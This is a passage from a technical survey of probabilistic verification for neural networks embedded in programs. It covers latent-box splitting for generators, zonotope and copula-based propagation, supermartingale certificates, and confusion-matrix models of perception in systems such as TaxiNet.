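| 0.1 | 115.4 | 421,800 | 8.07 × 10¹⁴ |

The lower two rows are identical, and the five boxes in each row gave the same bound. Mangal and colleagues explain that once the latent box reaches a certain size, the image box computed by interval arithmetic through the generator contains every possible image, so the result is only a bound on the global Lipschitz constant. A latent half-width of 0.001 is already large enough for this to happen.

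For the large classifier, even the smallest boxes give a useless bound. Its constant is $8 \times 10^{14}$, so the bound allows the output to change by up to 800 billion when an image moves by a distance of 0.001. The large classifier has seven convolutional layers, compared with two in the small one.

### Why 100 latent dimensions are too many

Mangal and colleagues don't report how much probability their boxes hold, but it is easy to calculate. A standard normal value lies within 0.1 of a given point with probability at most 0.0797, and it reaches this maximum when the point is 0. A box of half-width 0.1 in 100 independent dimensions therefore has a probability of at most

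$$0.0797^{100} \approx 10^{-110}.$$

At a half-width of 0.001 the limit is about $10^{-310}$, and at 0.00001, the only size with an informative MNIST bound, it is about $10^{-510}$. Covering even half of the latent distribution with boxes of half-width 0.1 would take more than $10^{109}$ of them however they were chosen, which is too many for any computer to analyze.

A single box that holds half of the probability would need a half-width of about 2.7, which is 2,700 times the size at which the MNIST bound had already become global. A method tighter than interval arithmetic would lose less information in the generator, but it would have to stay informative on boxes thousands of times wider.

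Splitting the latent space into more boxes can also weaken PROLIP's proof, because of how it counts pairs. Mangal and colleagues sketch a search that analyses one box after another and adds up the probabilities from step 4, but they leave open how to choose the boxes. Each probability covers only pairs in which both latent vectors fall in the same box. If $N$ equally likely boxes covered the whole space, the sum would be $N \times (1/N)^2 = 1/N$, which shrinks as $N$ grows. For non-overlapping boxes to reach a total of 95%, one box would have to hold at least 95% of the probability. This problem doesn't arise for a harm probability, because harm depends on a single run and the probabilities of the boxes add up.

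### Generators with few latent dimensions

The obstacle is the number of latent dimensions, so generators with only a few are much easier to analyse. The cGAN benchmark in the verification competition joins an image generator to a discriminator that estimates how far away the car in the picture is. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the generator takes the intended distance and four noise values, and the tool must prove that the estimate stays close to the intended distance. The benchmark restricts all five inputs to small ranges. But if the noise values are standard normal and the intended distance is fixed, 810,000 boxes of half-width 0.1 cover 98.9% of the noise distribution, which is a large but not impossible number.

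With a single latent dimension, the bounds can be very tight. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) draw a random point on the line between the latent vectors of two face images, generate the corresponding face and ask whether a second network still detects a given attribute. Their tool, ApproxLine, cuts the line wherever a ReLU switches on or off, so that the network is affine on each segment, and gives each segment its share of the probability. When there are too many segments, the tool replaces short neighbouring ones with a box that carries their total probability.

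Finally, ApproxLine measures the remaining segments exactly and counts the boxes as in box splitting. For two networks with almost 100,000 neurons in total, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds was below 0.002 after less than 30 seconds. In one case, it moved a face along the direction that adds a moustache and proved that the detector still correctly outputs "no beard" with a probability between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

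Analysis with zonotopes proved nothing on comparable problems with handwritten digits. A zonotope is convex, so if it contains the first and last image, it also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which looks like neither. ApproxLine avoids such images by keeping separate segments. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also certifies a classifier on a segment of latent space, and its soundness proof holds for any sound verifier. But a segment has probability 0 in a latent space of 32 or 64 dimensions, so neither result bounds the probability of harm over the generator's full distribution.

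One can also change the program instead of covering its whole latent space. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025) take generators that plan a system's movements and search for latent boxes on which a verifier proves that every generated plan meets the specification. They then draw latent vectors only from those boxes. The modified generator meets the specification with probability 1, even if the boxes contain very little of the original distribution's probability. For the original generator, the same boxes give only a lower bound on the probability of a safe plan, and Giacomarra and colleagues say that finding all the safe latent vectors is generally infeasible.

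### Recent work on joining the two kinds of tool

Little work from 2025 or 2026 joins a network verifier to an analyser for general probabilistic programs with loops and observations. The box-splitting method of Li and colleagues bounds the harm probability of a network alone. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) uses a theory from program analysis to follow an input density through a network, but it also leaves out the surrounding program. FairSquare analyses whole programs, but only those without observations or recursion, as Beutner and colleagues point out.

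One reason may be that the field has had other priorities. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that researchers have concentrated on efficient verification algorithms and treated programming language support as secondary or unimportant.

The closest recent attempt is by Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*. In their systems, networks estimate the probabilities of simple facts, and logical rules combine these into the probability of an answer. In a driving example, one network estimates the chances of a red light and of a car in front, and another decides whether to brake or accelerate. The rules require braking in either case and forbid doing both at once. The probability that the rules hold is then

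$$P(\text{brake}) + \bigl(1 - P(\text{red light})\bigr)\bigl(1 - P(\text{car in front})\bigr)\,P(\text{accelerate}).$$

A compiler can turn any such set of rules into additions, subtractions and multiplications, although the result may be very large. Manginas and colleagues add these operations to the networks as extra layers and pass the whole graph to an ordinary network verifier. This reverses the built-in-function approach by making the program part of the network. It works because the rules contain no loops and no random draws that the analysis has to follow one by one.

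Their experiments also measure how much each part of the program loosens the bounds. The task was to add handwritten digits when every pixel could change by up to 0.001. Interval arithmetic through the whole graph bounded the probability of the correct sum between 0.871 and 0.982 for two digits, and between 0.716 and 0.958 for five, averaged over the test images. When a solver handled the rules exactly and interval arithmetic handled only the network, the five-digit bounds were 0.731 and 0.928. Interval arithmetic in the rules therefore accounts for about 0.045 of the total width of 0.242. The solver was much slower, and for five digits with pixel changes of 0.01 it finished no examples in 72 hours.

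In the driving example the networks are larger and the rules are simple, so nearly all the looseness in the bounds comes from the networks. With pixel changes of up to 0.00001, interval arithmetic proved for 97% of the images that the rules still hold with a probability above one half. That share fell to 6% at 0.0005 and to zero at 0.001. These bounds cover every small change to a given image, but they don't give a probability over the images that a car would meet. To get one, the analyst would have to feed the networks a distribution over images, which again requires a generator with few latent dimensions.

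## Keeping track of dependence when network outputs feed later steps

An analysis that treats a network as a built-in function passes on an interval for the network's output but does not record how that output depends on earlier draws. In a loop where a controller's output changes the next state it receives, the resulting error can grow at every step.

Suppose a state $s$ starts in [−1, 1]. At each step, a network computes a correction $a(s) = -0.5s$, and the program adds it to the state. The new state is $0.5s$, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5] after the first step. An analysis that stores only intervals adds [−1, 1] for the state to [−0.5, 0.5] for the correction and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. The result is too wide because the analysis allows a state of 1 to occur with a correction of +0.5, although the network always returns −0.5 for that state. The computed half-width grows by a factor of 1.5 at each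 step, while the true half-width halves, so after ten steps they are about 57.7 and 0.001.

### Keeping the link when propagating sets

Zonotopes represent every quantity in terms of shared noise symbols, so they preserve the dependence between the state and the correction. If the state is $\varepsilon$ and the correction is $-0.5\varepsilon$, their sum is exactly $0.5\varepsilon$. A ReLU network that computes the correction as 0.5 ReLU(−$s$) − 0.5 ReLU($s$) adds some error, because both ReLUs are unstable and the strips around them add a quarter of the state's half-width at each step. The half-width is then multiplied by 0.75 at each step and reaches 0.056 after ten steps. That is still 58 times too wide, but the bound now shrinks, as the true range does.

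Splitting the initial draw at 0 removes this error. On each half, one ReLU stays on and the other stays off at every step, so the zonotope result is exact. Splitting also helps plain intervals, but much less. Ten steps multiply the half-width of every small box by 57.7, so it takes about 580 boxes to keep the final range within ±0.1, and each further step multiplies that number by about 1.5.

Zonotopes record only linear links. If a step computes $s^2$, the possible pairs of $s$ and $s^2$ form a curve, and a zonotope has to include the area around it. Polynomial zonotopes can store the curve exactly because they also allow powers and products of the shared symbols. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe how to push them through a loop:

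1. Carry out additions and multiplications exactly.
2. Replace any other function, such as a sigmoid, by a polynomial plus a proved limit on its error over the current range.
3. Merge some of the terms when the expression gets too long, which loses some of the links.

If the set contains every possible state before a step, it also contains every possible state after it, so the bounds stay sound however many times the loop runs. Taylor models are similar. They represent each quantity as a polynomial in the initial values plus an interval for the accumulated error. Only the polynomial part preserves the dependence between quantities, so the bounds loosen once the error dominates.

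Most tools get the polynomials in step 2 from Taylor expansions, which are accurate near the centre of the range but can fail further out. Sharp switches between control modes are especially difficult. The Taylor expansion of a sigmoid of $x/0.1$ around the switching point converges only within about 0.31 of that point, so raising the degree doesn't help on a wider set. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole range at once. With degree-10 polynomials for $1/(1+25x^2)$ on [−1, 1], the Taylor bounds are 30 million times as wide as the true range, and the Chebyshev bounds are 1.3 times as wide. In some control loops, this change alone was enough to prove a specification that was undecided with Taylor expansions. It makes no difference if the loop contains only polynomials, because step 2 isn't needed.

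An annual competition compares tools for control loops that contain neural networks. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) were tested on 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026).

Set-based tools show whether any run can reach harm, but not how probable harm is. If all the randomness is in the starting state, the analyst can split the starting states into boxes and add up the probabilities of the boxes from which no run reaches harm. But if every step also draws noise, 50 steps add at least 50 draws, and splitting each draw's range into just two intervals gives about $10^{15}$ boxes. The analyst can avoid this by letting the noise take any value in an interval at every step, but the result then has to hold for the worst sequence of noise values, however improbable.

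### How unknown dependence widens a probability

The same loss occurs when the analysis propagates probabilities instead of sets. If two independent events each have probability 0.1, both happen with probability 0.01. If nothing is known about their dependence, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0, when they never coincide, to 0.1, when they always do.

In a loop, the simplest sound approach is the union bound. If the probability of harm is at most $p$ at each of $T$ steps, the probability of harm at some step is at most $Tp$. With $p = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the bound is 0.1. The true probability is 0.095 if the steps are independent and 0.001 if the same runs fail at every step. The union bound is nearly exact when failures occur in different runs, but can be too high by a factor of $T$ when they occur in the same runs.

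Assuming independence without justification is worse, because it can give a wrong answer. Suppose the state in the earlier loop is uniform on [−1, 1], so the correction is uniform on [−0.5, 0.5]. The new state never exceeds 0.5, but an analysis that treated the state and the correction as independent would put the probability of exceeding 0.5 at 0.25. Allowing for every possible dependence would bound that probability between 0 and 0.5, which is sound but very loose.

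### P-boxes, Dempster–Shafer structures and copulas

A p-box is a pair of cumulative distribution functions that bound the true one. It can describe, for example, a sensor error that is normally distributed with a mean somewhere between 0 and 1. Software usually approximates a p-box with a Dempster–Shafer structure, which is a list of intervals, each with a probability. The structure doesn't specify where in an interval the probability lies, and the intervals may overlap. The probability of an event is at least the total probability of the intervals inside it, and at most the total probability of the intervals that intersect it. Box splitting uses the same rule when it counts undecided boxes only towards the upper bound.

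A p-box describes one quantity at a time, so the analyst needs something else to describe dependence. A copula is a function $C$ that combines the separate distributions $F_X$ and $F_Y$ into a joint one:

$$P(X \le x \text{ and } Y \le y) = C\bigl(F_X(x), F_Y(y)\bigr).$$

For independent quantities, $C(u,v) = uv$. Every copula lies between $\max(0, u+v-1)$ and $\min(u,v)$. At $u = v = 0.1$, these formulas give the probability of 0.01 and the range from 0 to 0.1 in the example of the two events. Partial knowledge of the dependence can narrow this range. If the analyst knows only that $C(u,v)$ is never below $uv$, so that low values tend to occur together, the joint probability is between 0.01 and 0.1.

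### From interval structures to imprecise copulas

Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, compare three ways to push Dempster–Shafer structures through a ReLU network. Their small test network has two independent inputs, uniform on [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. Its hidden neurons compute ReLU($x_1 - x_2$) and ReLU($x_1 + x_2$), and its outputs are the difference and the sum of those two values. The difference is −2 or less with probability 0, and the sum is 2 or more with probability 0.25. The three methods give these bounds:

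| Method | Intervals per input | Difference ≤ −2 | Sum ≥ 2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval structures | 100 | 0–0.07 | 0.05–0.52 | 0.02 s |
| Interval structures | 1,000 | 0–0.063 | 0.062–0.502 | 2.4 s |
| Probabilistic zonotopes | 100 | 0–0.26 | 0–0.76 | 0.01 s |
| Probabilistic zonotopes | 1,000 | 0–0.251 | 0–0.751 | 1.2 s |
| Zonotopic structures | 100 | 0–0.0014 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.03 s |
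| Zonotopic structures | 1,000 | 0–0.000003 | 0.25–0.251 | 3 s |

The interval version keeps a separate structure for each neuron. It accepts inputs with any known or unknown dependence, but after the first layer it has to allow for every possible dependence between the two hidden neurons. Dividing the inputs ten times as finely therefore hardly tightens the bounds.

The probabilistic zonotope method propagates a single zonotope for the whole input range through the network and attaches a structure to each noise symbol. This takes one pass and keeps the linear links, but the strips around the ReLUs must be wide enough for the whole input range, and finer cuts don't narrow them.

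Zonotopic structures use a separate zonotope for each combination of input intervals. This preserves the dependence between variables, and the approximation tightens as the intervals narrow, so the bounds converge. However, each additional input multiplies the number of zonotopes. The method also needs independent inputs, because it multiplies their probabilities.

On the ACAS Xu networks, Goubault and colleagues divided the five inputs into 600,000 combinations. For nine networks and one safety property, the zonotopic method took 40 to 52 seconds, compared with 140 to 505 for ProbStar when it discarded improbable sets. ProbStar's gap between lower and upper bounds was smaller on six of the nine networks, but it estimates its probabilities numerically, whereas the zonotopic bounds are proved. On four rocket-landing problems, the zonotopic method was faster than ProbStar and gave tighter bounds.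 It took 69 to 84 seconds and gave upper bounds from 0.0006 to 0.034, but its lower bound was 0 in all four, so it couldn't show that harm was possible.

These bounds may still be much wider than necessary. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) say that the set-based method is too conservative, and they develop a way of sampling from p-boxes to partly measure this conservatism. They also prove error bounds for samples that cover the input p-boxes densely enough.

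To handle dependent inputs, Goubault and colleagues replace the product of the probabilities with the probability that a known copula assigns to each combination of inputs. An index records which input combinations led to each interval in the next layer, so the dependence between neurons carries over. ReLUs complicate this because they map all negative values to 0, which concentrates an uncertain amount of probability at that point. The method merges every interval that could contribute to this probability, which loses some precision.

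The newest version no longer requires the copula to be known. In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) attach a range of probabilities to each interval, which they call an interval belief structure, and replace the copula with lower and upper limits on it. The resulting bounds hold for every input distribution and every dependence within those limits. This is the most general of the methods, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and the number of intervals multiplies at every affine step. A neuron that adds ten inputs with ten intervals each would have $10^{10}$ intervals. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues leave an implementation to future work and expect that it will have to merge intervals to stay tractable.

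### Working backwards over cells of the state space

An analyst can avoid carrying a distribution forward by calculating backwards from the end of the run. This works if the next state depends only on the current state and fresh random draws. *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for models of the world learned from data. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, instead of fixed values, to express uncertainty about what it has learned. In this paper, the network predicts the next state from the current state and the controller's action, and the model adds Gaussian noise.

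The aim is to bound the probability of reaching a goal within $N$ steps without entering an unsafe state first. Let $V_k(s)$ be the probability of success from state $s$ at step $k$. At the end, $V_N$ is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. Before that, $V_k$ is 1 in the goal and 0 in unsafe states, and in every other state it is the average of $V_{k+1}$ over the possible next states. Wicker and colleagues cut the state space into cells and compute one lower bound per cell, much as in an interval Markov decision process, a finite model whose transition probabilities lie within known limits. For each cell and step, their algorithm does the following:

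1. Choose a threshold $v$ from the bounds already computed for nearby cells at the next step.
2. Draw some weights at random and widen them into a small box of weights.
3. Push the cell, the box of weights and a range of noise values through the network with bound propagation, which gives a box of possible next states.
4. Keep the box of weights if every cell it can lead to has a bound of at least $v$.
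5. After many draws, multiply $v$ by the total probability of the weights kept and by the probability that the noise stays within its range.

With $m$ intervals for each of $n$ state variables, this takes $N m^n$ cell evaluations. At 20 intervals per variable, four variables give 160,000 cells and twelve give about $4 \times 10^{15}$.

The test system, a point mass steering around obstacles, had two position and two velocity coordinates. Certifying 50 steps took six hours on 90 processor cores. In three obstacle layouts, ordinary trained controllers succeeded in 79% to 82% of simulated runs, but the certified lower bound averaged only 0.19 to 0.21 over the state space. When Wicker and colleagues chose the controller's actions to maximise the bound, it averaged 0.60 to 0.79, and success in simulation rose to between 94% and 100%. The simulated and certified figures cover different starting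 states, so the difference between them only roughly measures how loose the bound is.

Part of the looseness comes from step 5. The experiments used a noise range that holds 99% of the probability in each coordinate, so with four coordinates every step multiplies the bound by at most 0.96. A state that needs ten steps to reach the goal can't get a bound above 0.67, even if success is certain. A wider noise range would raise this limit but also enlarge the boxes in step 3.

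Deeper networks gave looser bounds, with averages of 0.81, 0.76 and 0.62 for one, two and three layers. Drawing more weights raised the three-layer average to 0.87 but took 1.5 times as long, so too few draws caused much of the loss. A large number of state variables is harder to handle than depth. Wicker and colleagues report a bound of about 0.5 for a 48-dimensional system, but only for a single step.

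The model itself also assumes independence, because it draws new weights at every step. If the uncertainty is about which fixed network describes the world, one draw should last for the whole run. If each draw has a 10% chance of giving bad weights, 10% of runs use bad weights throughout when weights are drawn once per run, whereas about 65% use them at least once, usually for only a step or two, when weights are redrawn at each of ten steps. Either version may have the higher probability of harm, so a bound for one doesn't apply to the other.

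### Certificates that bound the chance of ever reaching harm

A supermartingale certificate avoids both a fixed horizon and a distribution over states. It is a function $V$ of the program's state that meets three conditions:

1. $V(s) \ge 0$ for every state.
2. $V(s) \ge 1$ for every harmful state.
3. From every other state, the expected value of $V$ after one more step is at most $V(s)$.

The probability of ever reaching harm from a starting state $s_0$ is then at most $V(s_0)$. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With zero steps, the probability is 1 in a harmful state and 0 in a harmless one, which is at most $V$ by the first two conditions. Suppose the probability of reaching harm within $t$ steps is at most $V$ from every state. From a harmless state $s$, the probability of reaching harm within $t+1$ steps is the average of the $t$-step probability over the next states.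 This is at most the average of $V$ over those states, and so at most $V(s)$ by the third condition. The bound therefore holds for any number of steps, without any assumption about how failures at different steps depend on one another.

The hard part is finding a good $V$. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) trains a small ReLU network to serve as the certificate. The network is trained to meet the conditions on sample states and to have a low value at the start. A logic solver then checks the conditions for all states. If it finds a violation, the violating state is added to the training samples and the process repeats. A poorly trained network can make the bound loose but can't make it wrong, because the solver has to accept the network first.

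Abate and colleagues compare these certificates with the best linear ones. The neural bounds here are averages over the successful runs out of ten, using the version of the method that reads the program's source code:

| Program | Linear bound | Neural bound | Neural time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot beside a cliff (cliff crossing) | 0.4546 | 0.0591 | 50 s |
| Robot drifting towards safety (repulse100) | 0.0991 | 0.0268 | 10 s |
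| Hardware with a varying fault rate (faulty varying) | 0.1819 | 0.0865 | 8 s |
| Hardware faults (faulty marbles) | None found | 0.0649 | 45 s |
| Hardware faults in a simple loop (faulty loop) | 0.0181 | 0.0184 | 6 s |

The linear method took under half a second wherever it worked. On the simplest programs it was also slightly tighter, because the neural certificates there had a single neuron.

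Even an improved bound can be loose, as in repulse100, one of these programs. A robot starts at position 10 and moves back by 2 or forward by 1 with equal probability at each step. The program ends when the position falls below 0, and harm means passing 100. The function $V(x) = \varphi^{x-100}$, where $\varphi \approx 1.618$ is the golden ratio, meets all three conditions, since $\tfrac12\varphi^{-2} + \tfrac12\varphi = 1$. At the starting position it gives a bound of about $1.6 \times 10^{-19}$, far below the published 0.0268. A network with three ReLUs can't closely approximate such a steep exponential, so the shape of the certificate limits the bound much more than the proof method does.

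The figures for the simple loop don't match the program as printed. Its counter starts at 0, which makes the true probability of a fault 0.0198, higher than either bound. If the counter starts at 1, the true value is 0.0178 and both bounds are valid, so the cause is probably a misprint.

Certificates give only upper bounds, and some systems have no useful bound. If every step has at least a fixed positive chance of causing harm, as it may with Gaussian noise, harm is certain eventually and $V$ can't be below 1. The analyst then has to set a time limit and include the time in the state.

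In these experiments the certificates are networks, but the programs contain no networks. If a program calls a network, the solver also has to check the third condition through that network. For the loop at the start of this section, $V(s) = s^2$ meets this condition because $s^2$ falls to a quarter of its value at every step. A verifier that bounded the state and the correction separately could not rule out $s^2$ more than doubling. It has to bound the change $V(s + a(s)) - V(s)$ as a single function of $s$.

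## Classifier outputs that decide which branch runs

When a network's output only feeds arithmetic, a small error in its bounds usually causes a small error later on, but when the output selects a branch, a small error can force the analysis to follow both branches. Suppose a program brakes if a classifier scores "obstacle" higher than "clear road". The margin is the obstacle score minus the clear-road score, and its sign selects the branch. If the margin stays between 0.2 and 0.9 throughout a box, every run in the box brakes. If its bounds are −0.001 and 0.001, the analysis has to follow both branches, just as it would for −1 and 1, and tightening the bounds on that box helps only if they then exclude zero. With more than two classes, the margin is the best score minus the runner-up's, and the winner changes where the margin reaches zero.

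### What an undecided branch costs

Suppose the two branches end in harm with probabilities $h_1$ and $h_2$, and everything after the decision uses fresh random draws. Undecided inputs with total probability $m$ then contribute at least $m$ times the smaller of the two and at most $m$ times the larger. The ambiguity therefore widens the gap by at most

$$m\,|h_1 - h_2|.$$

On the 30 × 30 grid for the sensors, 30 of the 900 cells were undecided, so $m = 0.0333$. Suppose a disagreement of 0.75 or more starts an emergency procedure instead of counting as harm. The procedure ends in harm with probability 0.9, and normal operation ends in harm with probability 0.001. The harm probability then lies between 0.043 and 0.073, a gap of 0.030 around the true value of 0.057. If the emergency procedure were as safe as normal operation, the 30 undecided cells would add nothing to the gap. An analyst with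 several ambiguous decisions should therefore start with the one where $m\,|h_1 - h_2|$ is largest.

Usually the analyst has only bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$, and so replaces their difference with the larger upper bound minus the smaller lower bound. If later steps reuse the draws that made the decision ambiguous, these bounds must hold specifically for the undecided inputs, because the risk on those inputs may be much higher than the average over the whole branch.

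### How much probability lies near the boundary

Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of the signed margin, and let $r$ be half the width of each box. If the bounds on the margin are exact, every undecided box contains a point where the margin is zero. No other point in the box is more than $2r$ away, so all its margins are within $2Lr$ of zero. If $\rho$ is the average density of the margin over that range, then

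$$m \;\le\; P(|\text{margin}| \le 2Lr) \;=\; 4\rho L r.$$

For the sensors, $L = 2$, $r = 1/60$ and $\rho = 0.5$, which gives 0.067, twice the actual undecided mass.

The density of a network's margin is rarely known. Sampling can estimate it well enough to show how fine a split the analyst needs, and counting the undecided boxes then gives the proved figure. If the margin always rises with one input at a rate of at least $a$, and the density of that input is at most $q$ whatever the other inputs are, then the density of the margin is provably at most $q/a$. The intervals for partial derivatives described earlier can establish $a$.

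This limit becomes useless when the margin is nearly flat, because $a$ is then close to zero and a large share of the inputs may lie near the boundary. If the margin is exactly zero over a region, as can happen with a ReLU network, splitting the region further cannot resolve the tie. The program's tie-breaking rule determines the branch, but the analysis can use that rule only if it proves that the scores are exactly equal.

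Having many classes also makes the analysis harder, since any two of them may share a boundary. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. But only boundaries between classes that lead to different branches matter. If the program brakes for both cyclists and pedestrians, the analyst can compare the highest score within that group with the highest score outside it, because confusing a cyclist with a pedestrian does not change which branch runs.

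### Several decisions in one run

Suppose a program calls the classifier ten times on fresh inputs, and each call has a 0.0333 probability of leaving the branch undecided. The probability that a run has at least one undecided branch is $1 - (1 - 0.0333)^{10}$, or about 0.29. With 50 calls, it is about 0.82.

Ten calls also allow up to 1,024 combinations of branches, but most have almost no probability. Only about 0.4% of runs have more than two ambiguous decisions. The analysis can follow both branches for the first two ambiguous decisions in each run and leave the rest undecided, which adds at most 0.004 to the gap. If successive calls receive nearly the same image, the ambiguous decisions cluster in fewer runs, but the analysis must follow more branches in each of those runs.

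*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) prunes branches in a similar way. It turns the successive choices of a GPT-2-based planning model into a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and drops continuations whose probability is below a cut-off. The probability of success then lies between 0.974 and 1. The whole gap comes from the dropped branches, some of which were valid alternatives.

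### Decisions that rounding errors can change

A program that rounds its arithmetic may take a different branch than it would with exact arithmetic. Lohar, Darulova and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Choice in the Presence of Numerical Uncertainties*, bound the probability that this happens. If the program compares a result with a threshold $t$, and the numerical error is at most $e$, the decision can change only when the exact result lies between $t - e$ and $t + e$. The probability that the exact result lies in that interval is therefore an upper bound on the probability of a wrong decision.

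The first method tried was exact inference with a tool called PSI, which was accurate on small programs but failed on larger ones. The main example is a controller with three inputs that raises an alarm when a short polynomial is zero or less. PSI produced no answer for this example within 20 minutes. A static analysis with Dempster–Shafer structures and shared noise symbols took 0.63 seconds but gave a bound of 1.

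Their final method cuts the input space into 8,000 boxes, uses a logic solver to discard those that cannot reach the critical interval, and runs the static analysis on the rest. It does not use exact inference. For the controller, the solver discarded 87% of the boxes, and the bound fell to 0.0706 in 155 seconds. Splitting and discarding without the probabilistic analysis gave a bound of 0.0799.

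The improved bound is still loose. Integrating the printed controller program directly, with its 16-bit rounding error of 0.204, gives a probability of about 0.0023, roughly a thirtieth of the bound. This is probably because the boxes are much wider than the critical interval, so the bound mostly measures the probability in boxes that the boundary crosses. A smaller program, bspline2, shows the same effect. With 16-bit arithmetic, the exact probability is 0.00132 and the bound is 0.00138. With 32-bit arithmetic, the exact probability falls to 0.000001, but the bound falls only to 0.000057.

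The classifiers in the experiments were tiny. A linear classifier that used four measurements of iris flowers had bounds between 0.057 and 0.094 for its three decisions. These rose to between 0.087 and 0.158 when the analysis allowed for any dependence between the measurements. A neural network with two hidden neurons had a bound of 0.138. These figures cover only 32-bit rounding, so they probably far overstate the risk.

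### Replacing the network with a table of error rates

Cameras produce too many inputs for any of this splitting. A common alternative replaces the camera and the perception network with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each answer in each true situation. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. They grouped its outputs into five positions and three headings and counted its errors on 11,108 test images. The heading table is:

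| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws a reading from the row for the true state. The controller then chooses a turn, and simple equations move the aircraft. The result is a Markov chain. The model checker PRISM took under 0.1 seconds to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within 30 steps. The size of the chain depends on the number of states, not on the size of the network.

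The gap appears to be zero because PRISM returns a single number. That number isn't a certified bound on the real system, because the table's entries are estimates. For example, the table has a zero for reading left as right, but if the true rate were 0.14%, a sample of 2,101 images would still contain no such error about one time in twenty. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that network verification could prove some of these errors impossible.

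### What the table assumes

The table requires test images drawn independently from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and those conditions must not change. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both assumptions. They also treat position and heading errors as independent to keep the model small, though a joint table would avoid the independence assumption.

The Markov chain also assumes that, given the true state, an error in one frame doesn't make an error in the next more likely. But real errors often persist because their causes do. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet gets the heading right on 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Suppose half of all runs are dark throughout, and errors are independent within each kind of lighting. The probability of five wrong headings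 in a row is then about 0.010. A single table that pools bright and dark images gives 0.0016, which is too low by a factor of more than six.

Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate table for each lighting condition and combine them in sequence. They also derive rules that bound the probability of error when the order of conditions is unknown. This handles the causes of persistent error that a designer listed in advance.

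Safety mechanisms can depend on the same assumption. In the taxiing study, a run-time check rejected 17.9% of images. The system took another picture after each rejection and gave up after ten in a row. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 million. If a dirty lens causes them, the probability could be close to 17.9%.

Errors within one frame can be correlated too. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) simulated a hidden disturbance that corrupts several features of a scene at once, while the estimator assumed the errors were independent. Under heavy corruption, the single most probable state was correct as rarely as 3.8% of the time. A set of plausible states contained the true state in 84% to 98% of cases, which supports following several branches when perception is uncertain.

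Sampling the whole control loop avoids the table, but the result is again statistical. *SAVER* (2024) sampled the loop for TaxiNet with noise on every pixel and found that the aircraft could not get within a metre of the centreline with 90% probability.

### Confidence intervals on the entries

Replacing each confusion-matrix entry with a confidence interval shows how uncertain the entry is. TaxiNet classified 148 of the 7,035 straight headings as "right", so the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that entry is about 0.018 to 0.025. If this error led to a branch with harm probability 0.9 instead of 0.001, a single decision would add about 0.006 to the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

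The guarantee now has two levels. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) expresses it in the form "with 95% confidence in the data, the system is safe with at least this probability". Each entry needs a higher confidence level than the overall result, as with sampled verdicts on many boxes. Computation can also become a problem. Păsăreanu and colleagues could not compute confidence intervals for more than four steps within two hours, even after dropping every transition with a count of zero.

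A table also treats all the states in one cell alike, although an object detector may work better at the near end of a cell than at the far end. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) widen each interval by the change that a fitted logistic curve predicts across the cell. Their proof assumes that the true change is no larger than predicted. Small cells need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider to begin with.

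They tested this on a simulated car with automatic braking, which crashed in 330 of 500 runs. Their bounds contained the 95% confidence interval for the true crash rate at every cell size they tried, whereas a table of point estimates never contained the true rate. The 181,000 observations behind the table came from 500 approaches to the obstacle. Clopper–Pearson requires independent observations, and successive frames of one approach are unlikely to be independent, so the stated confidence may be too high even though the bounds held.

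The choice of cells can matter more than the data. In a simulated navigation task, Peper and colleagues proved a success probability of only 0.036 with cells 1 unit wide, but 0.9998 with cells half as wide. They also checked whether a table still fit a new environment by computing, for each cell, the probability that the new error rates lay inside the old intervals. The median over the cells was 0.65 to 0.78 in an unchanged environment and 0 in strongly shifted ones. The median can be high even when almost half the cells fit poorly, and those could include the dangerous ones.

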